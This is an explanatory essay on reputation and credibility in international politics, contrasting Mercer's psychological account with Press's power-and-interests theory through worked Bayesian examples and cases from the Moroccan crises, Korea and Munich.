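# Whether an adversary's past conduct reveals its disposition or only its circumstances

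## What it means to infer character from conduct

To infer character from conduct is to explain what an actor did by what the actor is like, and to expect similar conduct in future. Governments do this with their rivals, though scholars of international relations have argued for decades about whether they do it well, or do it at all. Most acts have more than one explanation. Suppose that soldiers cross a frontier and take a neighbour's border post. The government that sent them may want the neighbour's land and be starting with the post. Or it may have seen the neighbour mass troops nearby and concluded that whoever held the post would have the advantage if fighting began. The act is the same in both cases, but the neighbour should expect quite different behaviour once the frontier is quiet again.

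The debate and its vocabulary developed around states, but people who must rely on an AI system's record now face a version of the same problem.

### Terms

A disposition is a lasting feature of an actor, such as its aims or its willingness to fight, that shapes its conduct across situations. Circumstances are the pressures, opportunities, power balance and stakes that the actor faces at a given time. If a state seizes territory, an observer who explains the seizure by the state's character makes a dispositional attribution, and one who explains it by the troops across the frontier makes a situational attribution. The two explanations are compatible, since every act depends on both the actor and its situation. In practice, observers disagree about how differently the state would have behaved in a different situation.

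Resolve is how far an actor will risk war, or other serious harm, to get what it wants. In *Revisiting Reputation*, Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo (2015) use a similar definition from the political scientist Jonathan Mercer, and derive resolve from how much the state values what is in dispute and how burdensome it finds fighting. They class resolve as a disposition but allow it to vary over time and from issue to issue. This is sensible, but it brings resolve closer to circumstances than the word "disposition" suggests. For example, a state may be ready to fight for a province on its frontier but barely willing to fight for a distant island.

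Credibility is how likely an observer thinks an actor is to carry out a threat or promise. Reputation is a belief about an actor's disposition, drawn from its past conduct and used to predict its future conduct. A threat can be credible even if the actor has no reputation, for instance when a strong state with an obvious interest makes it for the first time. *Reputation and Status as Motives for War* (Dafoe, Renshon and Huth, 2014) uses "reputation" more loosely, for a belief about either a trait or a behavioural tendency. The difference matters because a tendency may come from a situation that never changes rather than from the actor's disposition.

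It may also be unclear whose disposition the conduct reveals. Renshon, Dafoe and Huth point out in *Leader Influence and Reputation Formation in World Politics* that a "country" is a bundle of agents and institutions, any of which could have a reputation. The border post may have fallen because of a president's ambition, an army's habits, or a colonel's initiative. The president's departure from office would give the neighbour a reason to relax only in the first case.

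### Willingness to fight and aims

Resolve and aims are two dispositions that are easy to confuse. A state's aims are what it wants, and its resolve is what it will risk to get it. A security-seeker wants to keep what it has, while an expansionist wants more at others' expense even when it is already secure. Either kind of state may be resolute or timid.

Suppose that the neighbour mobilises and the state hands the post back. It may have wanted the post badly and lost its nerve, in which case another push might win further concessions. Or it may never have cared much about the post, and another push, against something it does care about, might start a war. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo argue that backing down suggests that a state cares little about the issue relative to what it would lose by fighting. Very different states can fit that description, because it covers only the ratio between the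 two.

Suppose State A values the post at 50 and puts its losses from fighting at 60, while State B values it at 5 and puts its losses at 6. If each fights only when the prize is worth more than the losses, both give the post back. If the next dispute concerns something each values at 40, State A gives way again, but State B fights. An observer who had judged both states irresolute after the first dispute would be right about State A but badly wrong about State B.

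Firmness is ambiguous too, since a state that fights for the post may be an expansionist or a security-seeker that believes it can retreat no further. Glaser (2024), in *Fear Factor*, explains why the difference matters for policy. The standard prescription is to deter a "greedy" state, his term for an expansionist one, with military strength and displays of resolve. With an insecure state, the same measures create a security dilemma, in which one side's efforts to protect itself make the other side less safe and so more inclined to arm or strike.

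A state can have both motives at once. In earlier work on military strategy, Glaser criticised the two standard models of rivalry, the spiral model (frightened states provoke one another) and the deterrence model (weakness invites aggression), for overlooking states that are both insecure and greedy. Such a state might seize the post partly from fear and partly from greed, and a neighbour that addressed only one motive would still face the other.

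Most of the research concerns resolve. Dafoe and colleagues list ambition, greed and the absence of revisionist aims as separate kinds of reputation a state may have, but researchers have studied these less. Jervis, Yarhi-Milo and Casler (2020) criticise this neglect in *Redefining the Debate Over Reputation and Credibility in International Security*. Mercer and Daryl Press, the two best-known sceptics about reputation, also write mainly about resolve. Even if they are right that observers seldom infer weak resolve from a rival's retreat, observers may still often infer greed from an invasion.

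### Three questions about inference

People arguing about reputation often shift between three questions: what observers infer from an adversary's record, what they ought to infer given their evidence, and whether the record in fact predicts what the adversary will do. Answering one does not necessarily answer the others.

What an observer infers from a state's past conduct can be a poor guide to what that state does next. In 1982, Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands, a British possession that it had claimed for decades. According to Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo, the Argentine foreign minister, Costa Méndez, concluded from the Suez crisis of 1956 and from Rhodesia that Britain always made a deal and would not respond with force. Britain sent a task force and retook the islands.

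Whether his inference was reasonable is harder to settle. Britain had landed troops at Suez and withdrawn them under heavy American pressure, and a careful observer might have asked whether the United States would apply such pressure the next time. But one failed forecast does not prove the reasoning unsound, since an event correctly given a 20 per cent chance still happens about one time in five.

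Mercer and Press mainly address what observers infer. Mercer holds that observers attribute an adversary's hostile acts to its character and its concessions to pressure. Press's 2001 doctoral thesis, *What causes credibility?*, argues that power and interests determine credibility. Either account could correctly describe how governments reason even if they reason badly. A state's record might also predict its conduct very well even if no foreign ministry ever consulted it.

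### The border post in numbers

Dafoe and colleagues recommend that observers draw inferences using Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability for calculating how far new evidence should move a belief. The change depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the act is if the actor is of one type than if it is of the other. An act that both types would perform equally often has a ratio of 1 and should leave the belief unchanged.

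The figures in this example are hypothetical. Before the seizure, the neighbour thinks the state is an expansionist with probability 0.30 and a security-seeker with probability 0.70. In calm conditions, an expansionist would seize the post with probability 0.8 and a security-seeker with probability 0.2. The probability that the state is an expansionist and seizes the post is therefore 0.30 × 0.8 = 0.24, and the probability that it is a security-seeker and seizes the post is 0.70 × 0.2 = 0.14. The total probability of a seizure is 0.38, so once the state has seized the post, the probability that it is an expansionist is 0.24 / 0.38, or about 0.63, roughly double the neighbour's initial estimate.

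Almost any state might move first under severe threat, so let the two probabilities be 0.9 and 0.8. The same steps give 0.27 and 0.56, and the belief rises only from 0.3 to 0.33.

| | Calm conditions | Severe threat |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that an expansionist seizes the post | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Chance that a security-seeker seizes it | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Likelihood ratio of a seizure | 4 | 1.125 |
| Belief in "expansionist" after a seizure | 0.63 | 0.33 |
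| Belief in "expansionist" after restraint | 0.10 | 0.18 |

The expansionist is slightly more likely to seize the post under threat than in calm, but the security-seeker is much more likely to, so the seizure loses its value as evidence. Restraint keeps more of its value. With these figures, a threatened state that leaves the post alone gives its neighbour some reason for reassurance, and the neighbour's belief that the state is expansionist falls from 0.30 to 0.18.

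In practice the neighbour may not know how threatened the other side felt, particularly if the neighbour's own troops were the threat. Suppose it thinks calm and severe threat are equally likely, whichever type it faces. The probabilities of a seizure then average 0.85 and 0.5 for the two types, and the belief rises to 0.42. Two analysts with the same prior and the same news can therefore reach 0.63 and 0.33 without either making a mistake in reasoning, because one thinks the frontier was calm and the other does not. Dafoe and colleagues argue more generally that reading evidence through one's existing beliefs need not be irrational, because under Bayes' rule what an act is evidence for depends on what else the observer believes.

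### Prediction without character

A state's record can predict its conduct well without revealing anything about its character, as long as its circumstances last. Suppose every state in a region is a security-seeker, so their aims do not differ. Half of them live under severe threat year after year, and the other half live in calm. As above, the threatened states seize posts with probability 0.8 and the others with probability 0.2. An observer who cannot see the threats must judge the states by their records alone.

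A state that took a post at its last opportunity has a 0.8 chance of being one of the threatened ones, so the chance that it will seize again is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.68. For a state that held back last time, the chance is 0.32. To measure the inference from a record, Renshon and colleagues take the chance that an agent stands firm now if it stood firm before and subtract the chance that it stands firm now if it backed down before. Applied to the seizures, this gives a sizeable difference of 0.36, although character contributes nothing to it. Renshon and colleagues require that all else be equal, and that condition fails here because the states that seized posts before are more likely to be threatened.

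The forecast stays accurate as long as the threats persist. If they lift, every state in the region seizes with probability 0.2, whatever it did before. A neighbour deciding how many guards to post this winter may need only the forecast. But a neighbour considering whether to pull back its own troops has to know why the seizures happened, because pulling back would change the circumstances that produced the record.

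### Kelley's test

The social psychologist Harold Kelley proposed in 1967 that people distinguish between possible causes of behavior much as an experimenter does, by looking at what varies with the behavior. They make three comparisons. Consensus is whether other actors do the same thing in the same situation. Distinctiveness is whether the actor does it only in that situation. Consistency is whether the actor does it again when the situation recurs.

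These comparisons can point to different explanations for the seizure of a frontier post. If few other states would have taken the post, and this one takes posts from all its neighbours whenever it can, the explanation lies in the state. If any state would have taken the post, and this one does so repeatedly but leaves its other frontiers alone, the explanation lies in the post or in the neighbour behind it. Those circumstances are lasting, so observers can predict the state's conduct from its record without learning its character. If the state never repeats the seizure under similar conditions, the cause was probably temporary, such as a week of alarm. If other states would have left the post alone, but this one repeatedly returns to it and touches nothing else, the most likely cause is an old claim to that valley. Such a claim is a real aim, but it is narrow enough that other nearby states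 have little to fear.

McArthur (1972), in *The How and What of Why*, tested whether people reason this way. She gave Yale undergraduates sixteen one-line reports, such as that John laughs at a comedian or that Sue is afraid of a dog, and asked them for the cause. Sixty-four received information on all three comparisons, and 23 received none. Subjects attributed the response to the person in 86 per cent of cases when told that hardly anyone else responded that way, that the person responded that way to nearly everything of the kind, and that the person had always done so. Those without information did so in 24 per cent of cases. When told that the person had rarely responded that way before, subjects were much more likely to attribute the response to the circumstances.

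Consensus had the smallest effect of the three on whether subjects blamed the person, accounting for about 6 per cent of the variance, against nearly 22 per cent for distinctiveness and 16 per cent for consistency. If statesmen also give consensus the least weight, that is unfortunate, because it bears most directly on the figure that mattered most in the border-post calculation, the chance that an ordinary security-seeker would have done the same. Still, when the other two comparisons pointed to the person, learning that almost everyone responded the same way cut the share of subjects who blamed the person alone from 86 to 45 per cent.

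Students given no comparison information also judged what caused four everyday events, including Sue's fear of the dog and a man tripping over his dance partner's feet. They named the person alone 35 times and the dog, the partner or other object alone 3 times. McArthur interpreted this as a bias towards looking for causes inside the person. However, undergraduates reading about everyday events are in a different position from a cabinet reading about troop movements. McArthur also gave her subjects the comparisons, whereas a foreign ministry has to find them, often from a handful of cases that are only roughly alike. She acknowledged that her method could not show whether people would look for such information unprompted.

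## Mercer's view that hostile acts look like character and concessions look like pressure

In *Reputation and International Politics* (1996), Jonathan Mercer concluded that a nation's reputation is not worth fighting for. He was rejecting a common assumption among American strategists during the Cold War, that a state which backs down in one place invites challenges everywhere. Thomas Schelling, an economist who helped found deterrence theory (the study of how threats prevent attacks), argued that if the United States let one Soviet probe pass, bolder ones would follow elsewhere. President Truman justified intervention in Korea on similar grounds. Mercer's argument starts from social psychology, specifically how people explain conduct that they welcome or resent.

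### From an act to a reputation

For Mercer, a reputation forms in two steps. An observer explains an act by the actor's disposition, then uses that explanation to predict what the actor will do later. Suppose the neighbour mobilises, gets its border post back, and concludes that the other state is timid. If the neighbour relies only on counting soldiers in the next dispute, the other state still has no reputation in Mercer's sense.

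This definition excludes much of what other scholars call reputation. Mercer (2005), in *Rationality and Psychology in International Politics*, calls "situational reputation" an oxymoron. In his example, when everyone runs out of a burning building, the fire alone explains their behaviour. If one person stays inside, an explanation has to refer to that person's beliefs or desires. He argues that reputation is useful only where it explains why an actor behaves similarly in different situations, or why different actors respond differently to the same one.

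Mercer criticises game theory, which treats a reputation as a belief about a player's "type", meaning its private information about its own payoffs. He argues that the payoffs must depend at least partly on the player's character and desires, since otherwise the situation alone would explain its behaviour. Game theorists therefore assume that disposition is a good guide to future behaviour, but they do not defend the assumption. He thinks they need to, because psychologists have found that a person's behaviour correlates only modestly from one situation to the next. People do act in character in situations they themselves see as similar, but an outside analyst may not know which situations those are.

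Mercer defines reputation so strictly that past conduct may still matter even if reputations in his sense seldom form. A state's record can predict its next seizure merely because the threats against it persist, but by his definition such a state has no reputation. A government deciding whether to stand firm may not care about this distinction, as long as its rivals consult its record before choosing whom to challenge.

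### Welcome and unwelcome acts

The psychologist Fritz Heider observed in the 1950s that people explaining others' behaviour give too much weight to disposition and too little to the situation. Psychologists now call this the fundamental attribution error. By itself, the error is not an objection to deterrence theory, because an observer prone to it would attribute a retreat to timidity as readily as a firm stand to resolve.

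Mercer argues that the observer's desires also matter. He expects observers to explain an act they did not want by the actor's disposition, and an act they wanted by the actor's situation. Whether they want a display of firmness or a retreat usually depends on whose side the actor is on. The two kinds of act and two sides give four cases, which the table compares with the predictions of deterrence theory in its simplest form.

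| Actor and act | To the observer | Explanation Mercer expects | Reputation Mercer expects | Reputation deterrence theory expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversary stands firm | Undesirable | Disposition | Possibly for resolve | For resolve |
| Adversary gives way | Desirable | Situation | None | For irresolution |
| Ally stands firm | Desirable | Situation | None | For resolve |
| Ally gives way | Undesirable | Disposition | Possibly for irresolution | For irresolution |

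An adversary can therefore gain a reputation for resolve but not for irresolution, and the reverse is true of allies. Mercer in effect claims only that such reputations are possible, because a dispositional explanation completes just the first of his two steps toward a reputation.

The two theories disagree only about adversaries that back down and allies that stand firm, so evidence that a government thought its enemy resolute or its ally irresolute fits both equally well.

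In Mercer's theory, how an observer explains an act depends on whether the observer wanted it, so "ally" and "adversary" are only shorthand. A government that fears its ally will drag it into a war may find the ally's firmness unwelcome, and by Mercer's reasoning it should then attribute that firmness to character.

Mercer's 2005 article raises a difficulty for what his 1996 theory says about allies. The article says that people interpret a trusted actor's conduct generously and are suspicious even of helpful acts by an actor they distrust. For a distrusted adversary, this gives the same prediction as the 1996 theory. But an observer who trusts an ally should look for excuses when the ally backs down, whereas the 1996 theory predicts that the observer will blame the ally's character. The two can be reconciled if governments do not much trust their allies, or if a serious enough disappointment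 overrides trust, but either claim would need evidence.

### The border post over several rounds

Mercer writes about resolve, but the same asymmetry could distort beliefs about aims. Suppose the state alternately seizes the border post and gives it back, always in calm conditions. As before, an expansionist seizes the post with probability 0.8 and a security-seeker with probability 0.2. An expansionist gives it back with probability 0.2 and a security-seeker with probability 0.8. Each seizure then multiplies the odds that the state is an expansionist by 4, and each concession divides them by 4. An even-handed observer who starts with a 0.30 probability that the state is an expansionist returns to 0.30 after each seizure and concession.

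Now suppose that the neighbour scores each seizure at 4 to 1 in favour of the state being expansionist, but assumes the state made each concession under heavy pressure. Under such pressure, an expansionist would give the post back with probability 0.8 and a security-seeker with probability 0.9. A concession then multiplies the odds that the state is expansionist by 0.8 / 0.9, or 0.89, which barely changes them. A seizure followed by a concession multiplies them by 4 × 0.89, or 3.56. The neighbour's starting odds are 0.30 / 0.70, or 0.43. One pair raises them to 1.52, a probability of 0.60, and three pairs raise the probability to 0.95.

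A third government, which dislikes the neighbour, might welcome the seizures and regret the concessions. Under Mercer's rule, it would then reverse the explanations, scoring each seizure as a response to severe threat (0.9 against 0.8) and each concession as a free choice (0.2 against 0.8).

| Seizure-and-concession pairs | Even-handed observer | The neighbour | The neighbour's enemy |
|---|---|---|---|
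| 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.11 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.84 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.95 | 0.01 |

After six acts that all three watched, the neighbour is almost sure that the state is expansionist, and the neighbour's enemy is almost sure that it is not. The neighbour's belief is also very hard to reverse, because even if the state never seized the post again, it would have to make 33 more concessions before the neighbour's estimate of the probability that it is expansionist fell below 0.30.

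In this example, the neighbour misjudges the conditions, imagining pressure where there was none. If it had massed troops before every concession, it would be right to discount those concessions, as an even-handed observer would. This matters for Mercer's theory because states that give way to an adversary have very often just received a threat from it.

The same point applies to resolve. Suppose that, under a serious threat, a resolute state stands firm with probability 0.6 and an irresolute one with probability 0.1. Standing firm is then evidence of resolve at 6 to 1. Giving way has probabilities of 0.4 and 0.9, so it is evidence of irresolution at only 2.25 to 1. An unbiased observer would learn more from an adversary's firmness than from its retreat, because most states retreat when the threat is serious enough. So if governments draw strong conclusions from an enemy's firmness and weak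 ones from its concessions, that does not establish that their desires are responsible.

Allies provide a better test. The figures are the same when the threatened state is a friend, so an even-handed observer should draw the same strong conclusion from a friend's firmness. Mercer expects the observer to attribute that firmness to the situation instead. Experimenters have since tested the asymmetry directly on subjects, which avoids some of the difficulty of inferring it from diplomatic history.

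### Why Mercer thinks reputation is not worth a war

Suppose a government is considering a war that it would fight only to protect its reputation. If it backs down, Mercer expects its adversary to attribute the concession to pressure and think no less of its resolve. If it fights on an ally's behalf, he expects the ally to welcome this but attribute it to circumstances, so the government's reputation gains little. Mercer argued in 2005 that reputations for resolve rarely form, and that rational actors should therefore not fight wars over them.

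Mercer's theory still leaves a state one possible gain from standing firm, since an adversary may conclude that the state is resolute. NIDS, the research institute of Japan's defence ministry, summarises him as arguing that a state cannot acquire a reputation for resolve that is desirable for itself. This is accurate for allies but too sweeping for adversaries. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo derive from his theory the prediction that states which have stood firm will face fewer challenges, and they tested it statistically. But an adversary that explains firmness by character may also conclude that the state is aggressive, and arm itself accordingly.

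The harder case for Mercer is a retreat that disappoints an ally. By his own theory, the ally may decide that the state lacks resolve, which looks like a reason to fight. To keep his conclusion, he must also claim that the ally's low opinion would do less harm than the war. This may often be true, since allies usually have other strong reasons to stay together, but it does not follow from how people explain behaviour.

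Mercer also makes an argument that does not depend on biased observers. *The Cult of "Credibility"*, an article in The American Conservative, quotes his remark that believers in credibility need strategists to be "blissfully unaware of recursion". He was writing about whether American firmness in Syria would impress President Assad. If Assad knows that the United States is fighting to look resolute, he has less reason to believe that it is resolute.

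Suppose that a resolute state would fight with probability 0.9 and an irresolute one with probability 0.3. Fighting is then evidence of resolve at 3 to 1. If the irresolute state starts fighting for appearances with probability 0.8, the ratio falls to 1.125 to 1, and fighting is almost no evidence of resolve. This supports Mercer, but retreat still counts against a state at 2 to 1, because the irresolute state retreats with probability 0.2 and the resolute one with probability 0.1. Governments could therefore keep fighting to avoid looking worse than the others, even if none gained credit for it. The recursive argument shows why fighting may earn no reputation for resolve, but Mercer still needs his psychological claim to show that retreat is safe.

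The two arguments are also hard to reconcile, because one assumes an adversary who thinks carefully about why the United States is fighting, while the other assumes an adversary whose explanations follow his wishes. Real leaders may do both at different times, and if so, a government can take little assurance from either argument about a particular opponent.

### The crises before the First World War

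Mercer tested his predictions against those of deterrence theory in a series of crises among the European powers. He devoted chapters to the First Moroccan Crisis of 1905–06, the Bosnian crisis of 1908–09 and the Agadir crisis of 1911. Much the same governments took part in all three, so a reputation formed in one crisis could affect behaviour in the next. In 2013, Mercer wrote that leaders in these crises did worry about their reputations, but that their worries were often mistaken.

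In the First Moroccan Crisis, Germany challenged France's growing control of Morocco. Kaiser Wilhelm II landed at Tangier in March 1905 and declared his support for Moroccan independence. Under German pressure, the French foreign minister, Théophile Delcassé, resigned in June. Britain had concluded an entente with France the year before, and its prime minister, Arthur Balfour, told the King that France had shown a weakness that meant she could not at present be counted on. Balfour's conclusion about an ally that had given way fits Mercer's theory, but deterrence theorists would have expected him to reach the same one.

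Balfour's low opinion did France little harm. The Liberal government that replaced his supported France at the Algeciras conference in 1906 and authorised talks between British and French military staffs. This gives some support to the extra claim Mercer needs about allies, but these decisions came from a different government, which had its own reasons to fear a German success.

Germany's reaction to Delcassé's fall is more useful, because an adversary had given way. The French premier, Maurice Rouvier, offered Germany a bilateral settlement, but the Germans refused and insisted on a conference. As deterrence theory predicts, they may have concluded that the French would keep yielding. They may equally have thought that France was in a weak position, since its ally Russia had just lost most of a fleet to Japan at Tsushima. Pressing on made sense in both cases, so their conduct alone does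 not show which explanation they accepted.

British officials explained Germany's part in the crisis differently. Classics of Strategy relates that Eyre Crowe of the Foreign Office saw the crisis of 1905 as a seminal example of German conduct. His memorandum of January 1907 compared Germany to a blackmailer whom concessions only encourage. Crowe admitted that German policy might be confused rather than part of a plan, but thought Britain should respond the same way in either case. Thomas Sanderson, who had recently retired as the Foreign Office's senior official, wrote a rebuttal. He considered the Germans tiresome and hard bargainers with understandable ambitions, and pointed out how threatening the British Empire must look to foreigners.

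Crowe's reading is what Mercer would expect from an observer facing an adversary's unwelcome acts. But Sanderson, who worked for the same government, had the same record and presumably found German pressure just as unwelcome, read it differently. Mercer could answer that his theory describes a tendency that allows exceptions. Still, if officials with the same interests differ this much, knowing what a government wants is of limited help in predicting what it will conclude.

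In the Bosnian crisis, Austria-Hungary annexed Bosnia-Herzegovina in October 1908, and Russia supported Serbia's protests. In March 1909 Germany demanded that Russia accept the annexation, and Russia, still recovering from its defeat by Japan and the revolution of 1905, gave way. Deterrence theory suggests that Germany would have concluded that Russia lacked resolve, while Mercer's theory suggests that it would have attributed the retreat to Russia's weakness at the time.

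Some of the clearest evidence dates from July 1914, after the crises that Mercer studied. The German foreign minister, Gottlieb von Jagow, wrote to his ambassador in London that Russia was not yet ready to fight but would be within a few years. He expected Russian restraint, but attributed this to the state of its army rather than to timidity. Six days later the Russian foreign minister, Sergei Sazonov, argued for firmness in the Council of Ministers. According to the memoirs of the finance minister, Peter Bark, Sazonov said that Germany had taken Russia's earlier concessions as proof of weakness.

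This is close to the pattern Mercer describes, with one government worrying about its reputation while the other studies its armaments. The evidence is not quite conclusive, because "weakness" can mean a lack of resolve or a weak army, and if Sazonov meant the army, he had read the Germans correctly.

Evidence about an ally's firmness would count for most, and France's view of Britain provides some. Britain stood by France at Algeciras and again during the Agadir crisis, when Germany sent a gunboat to Morocco. Yet on 1 August 1914, with Germany about to attack, the French ambassador in London, Paul Cambon, feared that Britain would abandon France. As Mercer would predict, two displays of support had not convinced him that Britain was a resolute friend. But Cambon also knew that the British cabinet was divided and that no treaty obliged Britain to fight, so an even-handed observer could have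 been just as worried.

Historians disagree about these crises in a similar way. Verso's *Prudence vs Recklessness* describes some accounts that hold Germany and Austria-Hungary responsible for the war and cite a long record of aggressive acts, including threats against France over Morocco and the humiliation of Russia over Bosnia. Other accounts emphasise how the international system as a whole worked. Historians have far more documents than Balfour or Jagow had, and no stake in the crises, so at least some of their disagreement must arise because the evidence is hard to interpret, rather than from anyone's desires.

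### The Korean War

Mercer applied the argument to the Cold War in "Bad Reputation", a 2013 *Foreign Affairs* article that Appel (2013) quotes at length in *America’s Reputation Isn’t On The Line*. When North Korea invaded the South in June 1950, US Secretary of State Dean Acheson was certain that American credibility was at stake. He believed that the Western allies were in "near-panic" as they waited to see whether the United States would act. Mercer compares this belief with what the allies were thinking and judges that Acheson was wrong.

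A British cabinet secretary called Korea "a rather distant obligation". Prime Minister Clement Attlee answered that it was still an obligation. The French worried about American resolve rather than American weakness, because they feared it would lead to a major war over a strategically unimportant territory.

The French reaction is more instructive than Attlee's. His answer shows that he took the commitment seriously, but reveals little about what he would have thought of the United States if it had stayed out. The French did not want their ally to be so firm. Under Mercer's rule, they should therefore see this firmness as a trait of the Americans and expect more of it, so a state could after all gain a reputation for resolve with an ally that dislikes its resolve.

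Once the war was under way, according to Appel, Acheson feared that Chinese leaders thought the United States was, in the CIA's words, too feeble or hesitant to make a stand, and could therefore be bluffed. Mercer reports that Mao Zedong instead believed the Americans intended to destroy his revolution, perhaps with nuclear weapons. Mao had inferred this aim from the Americans' hostile conduct, and it was much more alarming than mere resolve.

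This is good evidence that Acheson misread Mao, but weaker evidence that the United States could safely have stayed out of Korea. Mao was judging a country that had sent troops and was fighting near his border. No one can know what he would have thought of the United States if it had let South Korea fall, and that was the opinion Truman and Acheson were trying to prevent.

The American withdrawal from Vietnam comes closer to a test, because the United States did give up. In the same article Mercer cites the political scientist Ted Hopf, who found that the Soviet Union did not think the United States irresolute for abandoning Vietnam. Soviet officials were surprised that the Americans had sacrificed so much for something the officials considered tangential to American interests. The retreat produced no reputation for weakness, as Mercer predicts and simple deterrence theory does not. Their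 surprise suggests, though, that they had learned something from the years of fighting, since a country willing to sacrifice that much for a minor interest might sacrifice far more for a major one.

Mercer (2013), in *Emotion and Strategy in the Korean War*, argues that actors worry needlessly about their reputations because they treat their feelings as evidence. A minister who feels humiliated by a retreat may, for example, take the feeling as a sign that others despise him. The American Conservative argues more cynically that politicians invoke credibility mostly as a pretext when they lack better reasons for war. This explains speeches better than private fears like Acheson's. A simpler possibility than either is that leaders worry about reputation because they have sometimes been right to.

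### The exchange in Security Studies

In 1997 the journal *Security Studies* published critiques of Mercer's book by the political scientists Dale Copeland and Paul Huth, together with a reply from Mercer. The critics objected to Mercer's selection of cases and questioned whether his coding of them fitted the evidence. Huth, quoted on the publisher's page for the book, also welcomed it as the first clear statement of a theory of reputation that does not rest on rational choice.

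Three crises within seven years, among a handful of European governments, are a narrow basis for a claim about international politics in general. But they do not seem an unfair choice, because Huth concluded from his review of the research that reputations matter most when a state faces the same adversary again or a dispute in the same region. Germany and France confronted each other over Morocco twice in six years. If reputations for irresolution did not form there, deterrence theorists have little reason to expect them to form between states on different continents with little history of dealing with each other.

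Russia is a less suitable case. Its army was in disarray in 1909 but growing quickly by 1914, so even a government that believed firmly in reputation would have had reason to discount the earlier retreat. In Sartori's (2016) formal model, defenders do not acquire reputations that affect later challengers when their willingness to fight is very likely to change between disputes. Germany's failure to label Russia irresolute might therefore show only that Russia's circumstances had changed a great deal.

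Coding is the more serious problem, because Mercer's theory depends on sorting explanations into dispositional and situational ones, and officials did not keep the two apart. When a diplomat writes that France is "weak", a scholar has to decide whether he means its character or its army. A remark that Russia "does not care enough" about Serbia is even harder to classify. It is dispositional because how much a state values what is in dispute is part of its resolve, but it is also situational because it describes the stakes of one crisis. A scholar who codes all such remarks as situational will find far fewer reputations for irresolution than one who codes them as dispositional.

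Coding desires carries a similar risk. The French case in 1950 shows that a scholar cannot assume allies welcome firmness and has to establish what each government wanted from other evidence. If the scholar infers that an act was unwelcome only because the observer blamed the actor's character for it, no case could contradict the theory.

Mercer argued with rational-choice theorists in his reply, "Reputation and Rational Deterrence Theory", and again in his 2005 article. In the later article, he denies that their models should be the standard from which all other explanations deviate. He argues that whether reputations form depends on how people think, and that a model that gets this wrong can lead a government into mistakes. He adds that rational models of reputation have repeatedly failed empirical tests, citing his own book and work by Hopf, Glenn Snyder and Daryl Press.

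Hopf and Press examined other periods and other governments, so their studies help answer the complaint about narrow cases. They give less support to Mercer's own theory. If Press is right that power and interests determine credibility, Mercer is wrong to expect an adversary's past firmness to make its next threat more credible, just as deterrence theorists are wrong about retreats.

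## Press's view that power and interests decide credibility

Daryl Press, who teaches at Dartmouth College, argues that leaders judge an adversary's threat by its power and interests, not its record. They ask whether the adversary can carry out the threat without unacceptable losses, and whether it has enough at stake to justify the losses it would take. They believe the threat if both conditions hold and dismiss it otherwise, whether or not the adversary has bluffed before. Press calls this the current calculus theory in his book *Calculating Credibility* (2005), and the power/interests hypothesis in his earlier thesis.

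### Power, interests and the border post

Suppose the state holds the border post and the neighbour threatens to retake it by force. The state's leaders think the neighbour values the post at 50, has a 0.6 chance of taking it, and would lose 40 in the attempt. The neighbour's expected gain from attacking is 0.6 × 50 = 30, which is less than its losses, so the leaders do not believe the threat. Now the neighbour brings up artillery, which raises its chance of success to 0.9 and cuts its expected losses to 30. Its expected gain rises to 45, which exceeds its losses, and the threat becomes credible. The leaders would believe it even if the neighbour had made the same threat twice before and done nothing, because the calculation does not include the neighbour's record.

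Power affects both the chance of success and the size of the losses. Interests enter the calculation only once, but they are harder to observe. The leaders can count guns, whereas they have to infer how much the neighbour wants the post. Some critics object that the leaders would infer this partly from the neighbour's past conduct.

Press and his colleague Jennifer Lind applied the theory to Syria in 2013, when advocates of intervention feared that American inaction over chemical weapons would embolden enemies elsewhere. In a passage quoted in Dartmouth's *Red Lines and Red Herrings* (2013), they found it hard to believe that North Korea's Kim Jong Un would treat American reluctance in Syria as permission to conquer a major American ally. The United States had far more at stake in South Korea, where it had troops, than in Syria.

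Press puts one limit on the theory when he says, in a remark quoted by Dartmouth, that power and interests drive a country's credibility "at least during crises". A government might therefore consult its rivals' records when deciding whom to challenge, but not once a confrontation has begun. His evidence comes from confrontations already under way, so it is less relevant to general deterrence, which is meant to discourage challenges before a crisis begins.

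### What each theory predicts

The rival theory, which Press calls "past actions", holds that leaders assess an enemy's credibility by its history of keeping or breaking commitments. *Fighting for Credibility* (Harvey and Mitton 2016) quotes Press's definition and criticises it as too simple. The definition is also narrow because it covers only commitments. If a state invades a neighbour without having threatened or promised anything, its record of commitments is unchanged, although most observers would think they had learned something about the state.

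The two theories differ about what leaders say in private and about how their estimates change.

| | Past actions | Current calculus |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons leaders give in private | Threats the adversary kept or broke | Its forces, its likely costs and what it has at stake |
| After a threat lapses | Credibility falls | No change unless power or interests change |
| After the adversary's forces grow | No change | Credibility rises |
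| Two observers know the same record but rate its forces differently | They agree | They disagree |

Press looked for the reasons in transcripts and declassified memoranda rather than public statements, according to HuffPost's *Credibility Past Actions*. A president who wants support for a war has an incentive to talk about credibility in public. In a closed meeting he has more reason to say what he thinks the enemy will do, although people try to persuade one another there too.

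### Germany's view of Britain and France

Press's earliest cases are three crises in which Germany had to judge whether Britain and France would fight. In March 1938 Germany annexed Austria. That summer it threatened Czechoslovakia over the Sudetenland, a border region with many German speakers, and in September Britain and France agreed at Munich to let Germany take the region. In 1939 Germany threatened Poland, which Britain and France had promised to defend.

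In *The Credibility of Power*, a review of Press's article on these crises, Suh explains why Press regards them as an easy test for the past actions theory. The crises came in quick succession and involved the same governments and similar demands, so if leaders ever use an adversary's record, they should have used it here.

Press (2004), in *The Credibility of Power*, concludes that German leaders judged British and French threats by the military balance rather than by the two countries' past conduct. They believed the threats when the balance favoured the Allies and dismissed them when it shifted towards Germany.

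The disagreement among the Germans in 1938 is the most persuasive part of this evidence. Britain and France had already let Germany send troops into the demilitarised Rhineland in 1936 and take Austria. Yet General Ludwig Beck, chief of the army's general staff, warned that an attack on Czechoslovakia would bring both countries into a war that Germany would lose, and he resigned that August. Hitler knew the same record and expected them to stay out. According to Suh, Press attributes the disagreement to different views of the military balance. Most senior Germans thought it was heavily against them, while Hitler considered Britain and France ill-prepared for war. The past actions theory doesn't explain why Beck was so worried.

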